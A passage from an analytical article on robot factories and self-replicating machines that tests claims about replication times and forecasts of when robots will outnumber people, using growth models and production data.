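| Precision assembly | specialised machines, collaborative arms, people |
| Tightening screws | people helped by collaborative arms, special stations |
| Scheduling work and tracking quality | software developed with Siemens |
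| Making motors, gearboxes, chips and other components | largely outside suppliers |

Every finished robot then undergoes more than four hours of testing and passes through a tunnel of bright lights that reveal flaws in its surface.

The jobs UBTECH gives its own robots are useful, but they consist of fetching and carrying to support assembly, roughly what humanoids do in other factories. Mixnews, a Latvian news site, reports that Figure 02, a humanoid from the American company Figure AI, spent ten months of 2025 at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where it picked up metal parts and placed them ready for welding. A research system that UBTECH developed for unloading succeeded 75% of the time in the laboratory, according to *Trung Quốc xây nhà máy 10.000 robot mỗi năm*, another article on Kiến Thức. A robot that fails that often needs somebody nearby, though the Cruzr robots in the factory may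 do better.

UBTECH hasn't disclosed what share of the work its robots do on their own, Mixnews notes. It also hasn't published full figures for how long they run without stopping, how often people have to step in or what maintenance costs, according to Kiến Thức. Without these figures, it's impossible to work out how much human labour goes into each robot, or whether that amount is falling.

The factory also relies on a great deal of outside industry. Pang Jianxin, a vice president of UBTECH, told Global Times that mass-producing complex components would be extremely difficult without the Chinese supply chain, unless the company gave up its cost advantage entirely. The supply chain for UBTECH's newer Walker S3 is more than 93% Chinese, according to a Taiwanese news report from the end of November (聯合新聞網, *陸人形機器人加速商業落地 整機出口將翻倍增長*). That figure covers a whole country, including its mines,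 chemical works and hundreds of millions of workers, so it does not show that the factory itself has high closure.

### XPeng and 1X

XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, started a production line in Guangzhou on 8 September for a humanoid called IRON. One robot went through automated final assembly and walked off under its own power. XPeng says machines carry out more than 80% of the line's "core manufacturing processes", according to Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026). This percentage has the same weakness as a closure figure, because it depends on what the company counts. It is a share of processes, so the rest could still take up most of the working hours if they include slow, fiddly jobs such as threading cables through a joint.

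The machines on the line are also a different kind from the one they build. XPeng plans to put its first IRONs in its own shops and industrial parks to greet customers, present cars, guide visitors, do inspections and handle small items. In a report on XPeng's third-quarter results by 孙 (2026), *小鹏集团三季度净亏8.7亿元，机器人明年将进门店试用*, the company's chairman, He Xiaopeng, explains that industrial work makes high demands on a robot's hands and its cost, while shops and homes put more weight on safety around people. XPeng has therefore automated much of the building of humanoids without giving that work to humanoids, so the robots it makes would not add to its capacity to make more, even if the line doubled its output.

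The line is not yet in mass production. In September XPeng was aiming to start by the end of the year, but it said in a press release on 25 November that mass production would begin in January 2027 (XPENG, 2026). At full capacity the line should finish a robot every two and a half minutes (Faisal, 2026). techAU's *XPENG's IRON humanoid walks off a new production line* points out that building one robot on a line doesn't show that the line can build a thousand, with few enough defects and enough spare parts to keep them running.

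1X, a company founded in Norway and now based in California, makes a home robot called NEO in Hayward, near San Francisco. It makes more of its own components than most competitors. 1X (2026) says these include motors, batteries, transmissions, structures and sensors, and that fully automated lines wind the copper coils for the motors. A RepRap's owner has to buy motors, so making them is a real gain in closure. But each NEO contains an Nvidia computer, and more than 200 people worked at the factory when it opened in April. The factory can make 10,000 robots a year, and 1X plans to raise that to more than 100,000 by the end of 2027.

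NEOs were not building other NEOs when reporters took a virtual tour soon after the opening. Bernt Børnich, the founder, said that having them do so was the long-term goal, according to *Robotics startup plans to build 10,000 home robots in California* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). He also said there would probably be more of these machines than people one day, and that getting there would take "a lot of hands that know how to help build", by which he meant human hands. For now, how fast the number of robots grows depends on how many skilled workers he can hire.

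### A replication time of four days?

It is tempting to calculate a replication time from figures like these. Western Standard, a Canadian news site, reported that the warehouse in Liuzhou contains "112 robots, automatic vehicles, and unmanned forklifts". A factory that makes 10,000 robots a year makes about 27 a day, so it needs about four days to make 112:

112 ÷ (10,000 ÷ 365) ≈ 4.1 days

Apparently, 112 machines can make another 112 in four days. If their number doubled every four days, robots would outnumber the world's eight billion people after 27 doublings, in less than four months.

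The calculation wrongly treats 112 as the number of machines at work. According to UBTECH's description in Global Times, and also Sözcü, 112 is the number of finished robots that the automated warehouse can store in its 65 square metres. Neither article gives the number of vehicles and forklifts, which are not included in the 112. Dividing the storage capacity by the output shows only that the warehouse would fill up in about four days if nobody collected the robots.

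Even with a correct count of the working robots, the method would be wrong, because it credits the robots with everything that the people, the other machines and the suppliers do. If the factory had 112 Cruzr robots carrying boxes, and the managers replaced all but one of them with people pushing trolleys, the factory could still make 27 robots a day. By the same calculation, the one remaining robot would now "reproduce" every 53 minutes, so robots would seem to multiply faster when they did less of the work.

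The ten-minute interval causes a similar confusion. Mixnews points out that several robots can be at different stages of assembly at once, so the gap between two finished robots doesn't measure how long either spent in the factory. If a line had 50 stations and each robot spent ten minutes at every one, a robot would come off the end every ten minutes but would take 500 minutes, or more than eight hours, to assemble. In Liuzhou testing alone lasts over four hours, so to finish a robot every ten minutes, the factory must have at least 24 under test at any moment. Neither figure includes the time suppliers take to make the motors, chips and bearings before assembly begins.

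The two headline figures, a robot every ten minutes and 10,000 robots a year, imply different operating hours. At one robot every ten minutes, a line running day and night would make more than 52,000 a year. It would need only about 1,670 hours to make 10,000, which is a bit less than one eight-hour shift each working day. Dividing 112 by the ten-minute rate instead of the yearly capacity would cut the "replication time" from four days to 19 hours, with no change in the factory.

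Liuzhou's real replication time would be how long the factory and its suppliers of parts and energy would take to build a second factory and a second set of suppliers without people. The factory has no such time, because it makes robots and sells them. Some of those robots could work in the next factory, and in that limited sense the output feeds back into production. But as long as people do a necessary part of the assembly, adding robots to carry boxes won't speed up the line once the boxes arrive on time.

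### Capacity and output

UBTECH sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size*, and 921 in the first half of 2026, according to Kiến Thức. The new Liuzhou factory's planned output of 10,000 robots a year is about nine times the company's 2025 sales, although the two figures may not cover quite the same models. 聯合新聞網 reports that UBTECH aims to make and deliver more than 10,000 robots for industry over 2026 and 2027 together. By the end of November 2026, the company does not seem to have published a count of robots finished in Liuzhou.

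PrimeBOT, a Chinese maker of consumer robots, reported that it finished its 5,000th personal robot on 25 October and its 10,000th on 8 November (Global Times, *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*). Its cumulative output doubled in two weeks, which would be very fast for a population that copies itself, but PrimeBOT's robots don't make robots. Its factory made about 360 a day over those two weeks. At that rate, the next doubling, to 20,000, would take four weeks and the one after that eight.

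## How a population of replicators grows when nothing limits it

A factory like PrimeBOT's adds robots at a steady rate, while robots that build robots add more as their stock rises. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, call the first kind of growth "Direct" and the second "Replicative". In their simplest forms they are:

Direct: dX/dt = q

Replicative: dX/dt = r × X

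X is the number of robots, and dX/dt is the number added per year. In Direct growth, dX/dt is a fixed output, q, so X rises in a straight line. In Replicative growth, dX/dt is rX, where r is the number of robots each existing robot adds per year, so X grows exponentially. Zaccone and colleagues class today's humanoid production as Direct because building a humanoid doesn't require an existing one.

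According to Freitas and Merkle, exponential growth requires plenty of material, energy and information, somewhere for the waste to go, enough room, and machines that last long enough to copy themselves. Shortages would eventually flatten the curve into the S shape that biologists call logistic growth. Even without shortages, the speed of growth depends a good deal on how the machines copy themselves.

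### When a new machine starts work

Call the replication time τ (the Greek letter tau) and the number of completed cycles n, so that the elapsed time is t = n × τ. In the simplest case a new machine can start on a copy of its own as soon as it is complete. Freitas and Merkle call such machines "birth-mature". Every machine adds one more in each cycle, so the population P doubles:

P(n) = 2ⁿ = 2^(t/τ)

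One machine becomes just over a million after 20 cycles. Only in this case does the doubling time equal the replication time.

A real factory would probably need time for installation and testing before it made anything. If that takes one full cycle, the population follows a sequence that Leonardo Fibonacci published in 1202 as a puzzle about rabbits. In Freitas and Merkle's month-by-month account, a newborn pair spends its first month maturing, so there is still one pair at the end. In the second month it produces another pair, making two. In the third month only the original pair is old enough to breed, so the total rises to three. In the fourth month two pairs breed, making five, and the totals after that are 8, 13, 21 and so on.

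Each month's total is last month's total plus the newborns. The number of newborns equals the number of pairs that existed two months earlier, since only those have had time to mature. With F(n) for the total in month n:

F(n) = F(n−1) + F(n−2)

After a while each total is nearly the same multiple of the one before. If that multiple is φ, the rule becomes φ² = φ + 1, so φ = (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618. The population therefore grows by about 62% per cycle instead of 100%, and takes about 1.44 cycles to double. If maturing takes two cycles, growth drops to about 47% per cycle.

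The seed of NASA's lunar factory needed a working year to unpack and then another to copy itself. If every copy needed the same, the number of factories at the start of each working year would follow the Fibonacci sequence: 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on. People take much longer to mature, relative to the time needed to produce one offspring. Freitas and Merkle put human maturation in the United States at 17 times the length of a pregnancy.

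Growth can also be faster than doubling if each part of a new machine starts working before the rest is ready. A half-built factory might already have some working lathes. Halfway through the cycle, the original has built half a copy, which starts work. In the second half, the original finishes the copy while the working half builds a quarter of another machine. The total is 1 + 1 + ¼, or 2.25 machines instead of 2.

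With k segments instead of two, the working stock grows by a fraction 1/k in each segment, so one cycle multiplies it by:

(1 + 1/k)^k

This is 2.37 for three segments and 2.44 for four. As k increases, it approaches e, about 2.718, and the population after n cycles approaches eⁿ. Freitas and Merkle point out that compound interest works the same way. At 100% annual interest, a deposit doubles in a year if the bank pays interest once, and grows by a factor of about 2.718 if it pays continuously.

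This approach works only if half a machine can do half the work. A factory with five of its ten lathes might manage that, but half a humanoid can't build anything. Freitas and Merkle know of at least one experimental demonstration of the approach, by Chirikjian's group.

Here are the four cases, each starting from one new machine.

| When a new machine starts copying | Long-run growth per cycle | Doubling time (cycles) | Machines after 20 cycles | Cycles to reach 8.2 billion |
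|---|---|---|---|---|
| After two cycles of maturing | × 1.47 | 1.81 | 1,278 | about 61 |
| After one cycle of maturing | × 1.62 | 1.44 | 10,946 | 49 |
| On completion | × 2 | 1 | 1,048,576 | 33 |
| Part by part, during construction | × 2.72 | 0.69 | about 485 million | 23 |

Freitas and Merkle round the populations to a thousand, ten thousand, a million and a billion, which overstates the last one. The replication time is the same in every row, yet after 20 cycles the fastest-growing population is nearly 400,000 times the size of the slowest-growing one. The gap is smaller in the last column, where the slowest-growing population takes less than three times as long as the fastest to reach 8.2 billion.

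### Several copies at once

A replicator might build several copies in each cycle. If it builds D of them and keeps working, every machine becomes 1 + D machines:

P(n) = (1 + D)ⁿ

Freitas and Merkle illustrate unlimited growth with the tribble, a furry animal from *Star Trek* that has ten young every 12 hours. If none die, the population multiplies by 11 each cycle, so one tribble becomes 11⁶, or 1,771,561, after six cycles (three days).

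Tribbles get their extra young for free. A machine that works at a constant rate needs twice as long to build two copies as to build one, because it has twice as much to make. Suppose one copy takes a year. After 12 years, the choice of batch size gives these results:

| Copies built at once (D) | Length of a cycle | Cycles in 12 years | Machines after 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 12 | 4,096 |
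| 2 | 2 years | 6 | 729 |
| 3 | 3 years | 4 | 256 |
| 4 | 4 years | 3 | 125 |
| 12 | 12 years | 1 | 13 |

Every machine does the same amount of work per year in each row, but a copy built alone starts working after one year, while a copy in a batch of 12 stays unfinished for 12 years.

Freitas and Merkle calculate that building copies in batches speeds up population growth only if a batch of D copies takes less than log₂(D + 1) times as long as a single copy. A batch of three must take less than twice as long, and a batch of ten less than about three and a half times as long. Savings this large are possible for some parts, since one mould can make many castings, but they would have to apply to nearly the whole machine.

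In *Sequences Generated by Self-Replicating Systems*, Darbro and von Tiesenhausen (1983) compared several replication schemes at NASA and reported little support for simultaneous copying, because it would involve large flows of material and complicated programming.

### Machines that wear out

So far no machine has broken down. Freitas and Merkle add wear with a formula from the study of animal populations:

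N(t) = N₀ × e^(R × t), where R = b − m

N₀ is the starting population, b is the birth rate (the number of copies an average machine builds per year), m is the death rate (the fraction of machines lost per year), and R is the growth rate. The formula spreads births evenly over time, so without deaths it gives the eⁿ law again.

If machines fail at a constant rate m, their average working life is 1/m years, and an average machine builds b/m copies before it breaks. The population grows if b/m is above one and shrinks if it is below. Zaccone and colleagues get the same threshold by dividing the rate at which robots build robots by the rate at which robots retire.

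Take robots that each build half a robot per year, or one every two years:

| Average working life | Death rate m (per year) | Growth rate R (per year) | Copies per lifetime | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.10 | 0.40 | 5 | doubles every 1.7 years |
| 5 years | 0.20 | 0.30 | 2.5 | doubles every 2.3 years |
| 2 years | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | stays the same |
| 18 months | 0.67 | −0.17 | 0.75 | halves every 4.2 years |

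A million robots of the last kind would dwindle to about 36,000 in 20 years, even if they spent all their time copying themselves, because on average they break before they have built one replacement. We therefore can't learn much about growth from a demonstration that a robot can build a copy of itself unless we also know how long the robot lasts.

Once a robot lasts long enough to build several copies, extra durability adds much less to growth. Darbro and von Tiesenhausen considered machines that build a fixed number of copies, one after another, and then stop copying. They wanted a limit because each further replication makes a defective copy more likely. With a limit of two copies, the number of machines built in each cycle is the sum of those built in the previous two, which is Fibonacci's rule again. After six cycles there are 33 machines, compared with 64 if there is no limit.

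The same arithmetic applies if the machines break down instead of stopping. A machine that fails after one copy only replaces itself, so the population doesn't grow. If every machine makes two copies before it fails, the population grows 62% per cycle. Three copies give 84% and four give 93%, while even machines that never fail give only 100%.

In Zaccone and colleagues' model, however, service life matters more than any other assumption they varied. They calculated how fast robots would have to build robots to match the human population by 2100 under 4,096 combinations of assumptions, with average service lives from five to 20 years. The rank correlation between service life and the required speed was −0.68, so longer-lived robots could generally copy themselves more slowly and still catch up. The results are consistent because the robots in this model multiply slowly. In the median case,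 a robot has to build only about two others in its lifetime, and at around that number a longer life still makes a large difference to growth.

Flaws that pass from one generation to the next would be a bigger obstacle to growth than a short working life. Darbro and von Tiesenhausen's last scheme caps the number of generations as well as the number of copies. If each machine builds two copies and the third generation of descendants builds none, the total stops at 1 + 2 + 4 + 8, or 15 machines. For 100,000 robots to reach 8.2 billion at two copies each, the copies would have to stay good enough for 16 generations. Chirikjian argues that copies get worse over the generations, but without a measured rate of decline, it is impossible to say whether 16 is too many.

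### How long until robots outnumber people

The date of the crossover follows from three numbers: the human population H, the starting stock of robots N, and the doubling time T of that stock. After t years there are N × 2^(t/T) robots. Setting this equal to H and solving for t gives:

t = T × log₂(H/N)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed. With 8.2 billion people and 100,000 humanoids, H/N is 82,000, which takes 16.3 doublings. The 100,000 is a round figure at the top of Zaccone and colleagues' range for 2025. There were 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, so they need only 10.7 doublings.

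| Doubling time of the stock | Crossover from 100,000 humanoids | Crossover from 5 million industrial robots |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8 years | 5 years |
| 1 year | 16 years | 11 years |
| 2 years | 33 years | 21 years |
| 6 years | 98 years | 64 years |

Nobody has measured a doubling time for robots that build robots, so the short estimates come from proposals and arguments. In 1995 Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed colonies of small solar-powered machines, called auxons, that would turn desert soil into more auxons. Freitas and Merkle give the auxons' doubling time as three to six months, and note that the proposal doesn't show the machines could get every material they need. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also argues that a robot population could double in months.

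Larger replicators may take longer to copy themselves. Freitas and Merkle plotted replication time against mass for 126 species and nine artificial systems, some built and some only proposed. Replication time rises roughly with the fourth root of mass, so a replicator 16 times as heavy takes about twice as long. They conclude that replicators a metre or more across may need months or years per copy, unless they can manufacture at the scale of molecules. The trend is a rough guide, and it gives about ten years for a 100-tonne machine, ten times NASA's trial value for the lunar factory.

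The number of industrial robots has grown at close to the rate in the six-year row. cursdeguvernare.ro's *Peste 5 mil. de roboți industriali activi în fabrici, la nivel global* includes a statement by Jane Heffner, the federation's president, that the stock of 5 million was more than double that of seven years before. The stock grew 9% in 2025, a pace that would double it in eight years. People produced this growth by buying more robots each year and building the factories to make them, so a stock can grow exponentially for a while without self-replication.

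The doubling time matters far more in the table than the starting stock. With a one-year doubling time, starting with 5 million robots instead of 100,000, 50 times as many, brings the crossover forward by less than six years. Halving the doubling time from two years to one brings it forward by 16 years for the humanoids. To save as much time while keeping the two-year doubling time, they would have to start with about 29 million robots instead of 100,000.

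Miscounting the robots therefore has a limited effect. If the true number of humanoids is 10,000, the crossover takes another 3.3 doublings, or a little over three years if the stock doubles yearly. Zaccone and colleagues varied the 2025 stock from 1,000 to 100,000 in their tests and found a rank correlation of only −0.09 between it and the required copying speed.

*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) argues that a space factory with a doubling time of under a year can become a large colony within two decades, while one that takes many years to double grows very slowly. In 20 years, a factory that doubles every year grows about a millionfold, while one that doubles every five years grows 16-fold.

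Exponential growth also makes the point at which robots outnumber people look further away than it is. If 100,000 humanoids doubled every year, there would be 102 million after ten years, or about one for every 80 people. They would outnumber people a little over six years later.

The formula treats the human population as fixed, which it isn't. Zaccone and colleagues derive an exact version for any two populations:

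∫ (g_A − g_H) dt = ln(H₀/A₀)

Here g_A and g_H are the yearly growth rates of the robot and human populations, and A₀ and H₀ are their starting sizes. The left side adds up the robots' lead in growth rate, year by year, until the crossover. The right side is the gap they have to close. With 10,000 humanoids and 8.23 billion people in 2025, the gap is 13.6, which means the robot population must double 19.7 times relative to the human population.

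Correcting for human population growth makes little difference. The United Nations projection that Zaccone and colleagues use puts the population at 9.66 billion in 2050, and the extra 1.4 billion people mean that the robots would need about a quarter of a doubling more to outnumber humans. The population then peaks at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and begins a slow decline, which would slightly reduce the number of robots needed.

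A predicted crossover date also implies a growth rate, which helps in checking the prediction. Zaccone and colleagues calculate that going from 10,000 humanoids in 2025 to as many humanoids as people in 2050 would require growth of 73.5% a year, which they place in the very high-growth tail of possible scenarios. At that rate, the number of humanoids would double about every 15 months.

### What imported parts do to the curve

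A limited supply of vitamins, the parts robots can't make themselves, can turn exponential growth into linear growth. Suppose 100,000 humanoids can each build one copy a year, but every copy needs a set of chips from outside suppliers, who can deliver at most 500,000 sets a year. The robots build 100,000 copies in the first year, 200,000 in the second and 400,000 in the third. The resulting 800,000 robots could each build another copy in the fourth year, but they can get chips for only 500,000, so the population then grows by 500,000 a year.

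From that point the stock rises by 500,000 a year, no matter how many robots are available to build more. After ten years there are 4.3 million robots, instead of the 102 million there would be with unlimited chips. Reaching 8.2 billion takes more than 16,000 years instead of 16, even if no robot ever wears out. Factories worldwide installed just over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics. At that fixed rate, reaching 8.2 billion would take over 13,000 years.

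If the robots wear out, they never reach 8.2 billion. With an average working life of ten years and a supply of 500,000 sets of chips a year, the stock levels off at 5 million, because replacing the 500,000 robots that then fail each year takes the whole supply. Just keeping 8.2 billion robots in service would take 820 million sets a year.

If suppliers increased chip output by 10% a year, the crossover would take about 78 years instead of 16,000, again assuming no robots wear out. The robot population would then grow exponentially, but the chip supply would set its doubling time at about seven years, and building robots faster wouldn't shorten it.

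Using fewer chips per robot helps much less. If a new design needed half as many, a fixed supply would be enough for a million robots a year, and the time required would fall from 16,000 years to 8,000.

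## How many robots there are, and the forecasts that they will outnumber people

Industrial robots have the best records because the International Federation of Robotics has collected figures on them for three decades. According to Daily Guardian's *Global industrial robot use doubles in a decade*, factories installed 542,076 of them in 2024, and the stock reached about 4.66 million. The Bulgarian news site Taralej, citing the federation's latest yearly survey, reports that factories installed nearly 603,000 more in 2025 and the stock rose to 5.08 million. The stock grew by only about 416,000, so about 187,000 older robots must have gone out of use, or at least been dropped from the count, that year.

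The International Federation of Robotics expects 655,000 industrial robots to be installed in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, growth of about 7% a year. If installations then stayed at 806,000 a year and each robot lasted ten years, the stock would level off at about 8 million, or one for every thousand people. If the stock instead kept growing at 9% a year, as it did in 2025, industrial robots would outnumber people around 2111. Robots are a small minority even in factories, where the International Federation of Robotics (2026) counts an average of 152 for every 10,000 employees.

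Household robots are far more common. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports sales of 34.2 million consumer robots and almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025. Nearly half of the professional robots move goods. These figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers, and the federation doesn't scale them up to the whole industry.

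*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates production for five kinds of robot. The doubling times below are for yearly production, based on the trend from 2022 to 2025.

| Kind of robot | Production in 2025, Denain and Rivière | Doubling time of production | Sold or installed in 2025, federation's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
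| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 7,000 (full-size, for professional use) |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | – |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | 603,000 industrial robots |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | 34.2 million consumer robots of all kinds |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | – |

Only industrial robots have a published figure for the number in use. The most numerous robots are the wheeled vacuum cleaners, and we can estimate their number roughly. If each lasts five years and production has grown at the rate in the table, about 115 million are in use, or one for every 70 people.

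Denain and Rivière also extend the trends to 2031 and get about 593 million wheeled robots, 312 million drones, 75 million humanoids and 24 million quadrupeds. These figures fit the growth rates only if they are running totals, not yearly output. The total is about a billion machines, still only one for every eight or nine people. Denain and Rivière consider the humanoid figure much more speculative than the others.

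### Why the humanoid trend is hard to trust

Estimates of how many humanoids exist depend on how the term is defined. The federation counts robots that have a human-like appearance and operate autonomously in places designed for people, whether or not they have legs, but excludes consumer and military models, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026). Gândul's *Previziunile lui Elon Musk la reuniunea G20* puts worldwide shipments in the first half of 2026 at 19,100, nearly all from Chinese companies. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan counts 36,000 for the same six months, including small, wheeled and pre-programmed robots, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Sees 100 Million Humanoid Robots by 2031* (2026). Of these, only 6,000 were full-size humanoids with what the industry calls embodied intelligence.

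The highest of these counts is six times the lowest, but if humanoids doubled every nine months, using the wrong count would shift the date when they outnumber people by less than two years.

The growth rate is the bigger problem. Shipments in the first half of 2026 were 3.7 times the 5,100 that Gândul gives for the first half of 2025, so they doubled about every six months. The trend that Denain and Rivière found up to 2025 seems to have continued, but they distrust it for two reasons. First, it starts from almost nothing, and going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Second, most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots can't yet do much useful work, and a laboratory doesn't need thousands of robots to study them.

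Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told The Straits Times that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 went to research institutions or to companies that use them to collect training data for AI. Carmakers, among the most eager early customers, were testing them in "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers".

Denain and Rivière give the trend some weight, because humanoid production is growing faster than that of many products at a similar stage and manufacturers have hardly begun to invest in automated production lines. They give more weight to the ten-month doubling time for quadrupeds, which already have paying customers in inspection and security. Chinese manufacturers now sell basic quadrupeds for about $1,600, over 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics charges for its own.

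### What a sudden demand for robots could do

Denain and Rivière ask how quickly production could rise if robots became able to do most manual jobs, making demand almost unlimited and money no obstacle. They use wartime production for comparison. The table gives the factor by which output grew each year before and after a sudden rise in demand, and the last column gives the ratio of the two.

| Product | Before | After | Acceleration |
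|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | × 1.25 | × 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | × 2.57 | × 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | × 1.32 | × 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | × 1.0 | × 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small video-guided drones, war in Ukraine | × 1.11 | × 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | × 1.0 | × 1.7 | 1.7 |

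Denain and Rivière use an acceleration factor of 1.4 to 2.2, the range for the most comparable cases, which exclude rubber and drones. For example, production of wheeled robots grows by a factor of about 1.22 a year. Multiplying that by an acceleration of 1.7 would raise it to about 2.07, so production would double in just under a year instead of three and a half. They estimate doubling times of 10 to 16 months for the established kinds of robot and 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds.

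It's unclear whether wartime production is a good guide to how fast factories could switch to making robots. Robots that could replace most manual labour would be worth far more than tanks, so companies might invest more and solve problems faster. But a government at war can order a car factory to make aircraft.

The other way to estimate robot numbers is to look at what would limit production, starting with new factories. In China a robot factory could open in six to nine months in a rush, though it usually takes 10 to 12, and in most Western countries a new one takes two years or more. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with some 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Those numbers aren't large for world industry, so the time it takes to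 open the factories matters more than the labour.

Most parts are plentiful. A million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of the cameras the world already makes. The scarce part is the precision reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, and the reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg. Each humanoid in Denain and Rivière's parts list needs six planetary reducers, for joints such as the hips, and four cycloidal ones, for joints such as the elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year:

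3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids

2,000,000 ÷ 4 = 500,000 humanoids

The current supply of reducers would allow about 500,000 humanoids a year, and only if nobody else bought any. That is about 30 times the 2025 output, but production would reach it in 2028 if it doubled every six months. Torque sensors and precise position sensors would run out next, at about 1.25 million humanoids a year. These limits are based on a parts list for a robot with simple hands. Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, has about 50 actuators in each hand. If most manufacturers copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more, which would cut the 500,000 limit to a third or less.

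This ceiling can rise because reducers need tolerances of micrometres, rather than the nanometres chips need, and can be made without clean rooms. Existing expansion plans would roughly quadruple output by 2030, and Denain and Rivière think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible if demand surges.

Putting factories and reducers together, Denain and Rivière suppose that the surge in demand comes at the end of 2027, and estimate how many humanoids a year the world could be making by the end of 2030:

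- 1.5 to 3 million looks clearly achievable;
- 5 to 10 million is plausible if reducer output grows quickly and the factories open on time;
- more than 15 million would take unusual luck, and probably robots with simple hands.

The wartime comparisons alone had suggested 10 to 30 million. The lower numbers seem more believable, because much of 2028 would go into building factories rather than robots.

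Even if factories made a steady 10 million humanoid robots a year and each lasted ten years, their number would level off at 100 million, far below the human population.

Denain and Rivière assume that people design, staff and manage all of this. They mostly leave out robots that build robots. They expect such robots to shorten the timelines, but only after the first few waves of production have put large numbers of capable robots to work.

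### Musk's billion

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, expects robots to build robots. On 1 September 2026 he told a meeting of G20 ministers that in ten years there would be "well over a billion humanoid robots", which he called "a conservative estimate", according to International Business Times' *5 Wild Tech Predictions Elon Musk Says Will Reshape The World*. Three weeks later he told the Chinese broadcaster CCTV that there would be 10 billion in fifteen years and 100 billion in twenty. Jin (2026), in *Миллиард роботов в течение 10 лет, 100 миллиардов — через 20 лет*, quotes his reasoning that if the number roughly doubles every year, it grows tenfold every three or four years.

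The crossover formula gives the doubling times that such forecasts require. The table starts from a generous 100,000 humanoids in 2026.

| Forecast | Growth | Doubling time of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, May 2026: at least 100 million in five years | × 1,000 in 5 years | 6 months |
| Musk, September 2026: a billion in ten years | × 10,000 in 10 years | 9 months |
| Musk, September 2026: from a billion to 10 billion, then to 100 billion | × 10 every 5 years | 18 months |
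| Morgan Stanley: over a billion by 2050 | × 10,000 in 24 years | 22 months |

Musk's explanation doesn't match his numbers. Doubling every year would turn 100,000 humanoids into about 102 million in ten years, about a tenth of the billion he predicts. It would then take less than seven years to get from one billion to 100 billion, but he allows ten. To match his forecast, the number of humanoids would have to grow faster than yearly doubling until 2036 and more slowly than that afterwards. On his figures, humanoids would outnumber people around 2041.

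The growth needed to reach a billion humanoids is more plausible up to 2030 than after it. A stock that doubled every nine months would reach about 5 million at the end of 2030, and by then factories would be making nearly 5 million a year. That output is more than Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable, and close to the bottom of the range they call plausible after a surge in demand. But the same pace would have to continue for almost six more years. In the final year, factories would have to make about 600 million humanoids, which at Denain and Rivière's ratio would take 1,200 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

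Musk's forecast from May, which EconoTimes reports, fits much less well. Even if production reached 15 million a year at the end of 2030, the stock the following May would be several times smaller than 100 million.

Banks expect slower growth. According to The Straits Times, Bank of America estimates that 90,000 humanoids will ship in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030. At that rate, yearly shipments would double about every 13 months. Morgan Stanley also predicts more than a billion humanoids, but by 2050, with slow adoption until the mid-2030s, according to OKDIARIO's *Elon Musk, CEO de Tesla (55 años)* (2026). A billion humanoids in 2050 would be about one for every ten people.

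Tesla's record is a reason for caution. Musk announced Optimus in August 2021, and in April 2025 he said that thousands would be working in Tesla's factories that year. According to OKDIARIO, the company was still installing its first production lines in Fremont, California, in July 2026. The Fremont line had started by late October, according to the Russian technology site iXBT, but Musk said it would need about a year or more to reach 20,000 robots a week, or about a million a year. The world now makes enough reducers for half that many. Tesla plans a second line in Texas to make 10 million a year.

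A delayed start greatly reduces the number of robots forecast for a fixed date. If humanoids double every nine months but start a year late, there are about 400 million in 2036 instead of a billion, and if they start two years late there are about 160 million. They would still outnumber people only one or two years later than forecast, provided the growth rate holds.

### An older forecast for 2040

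The programmer and author Logan Streondj made an earlier forecast from 2014 figures. Business Insider's *A programmer turned sci-fi author has predicted that robots could outnumber humans* gives the year as 2040, but in Streondj's calculation that is when yearly production of robots equals yearly human births. He started with 5 million robots made in 2014, growing 15% a year, and about 130 million births, growing 1% a year. After 25 years:

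robots: 5 million × 1.15²⁵ ≈ 165 million

births: 130 million × 1.01²⁵ ≈ 167 million

Because people last longer than robots, factories would have to make more robots each year than there are births for robots to match people in number. Streondj assumed that people live 70 years and robots last ten, which would require seven robots for every birth. On that basis, robots would match people in number in the early 2050s.

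This date is still a little too early. If robots last ten years, the stock is ten times yearly production only when production is steady. When production grows 15% a year, most robots are new, and the stock is only about 5.8 times the latest year's output. Correcting for this makes the date about four years later.

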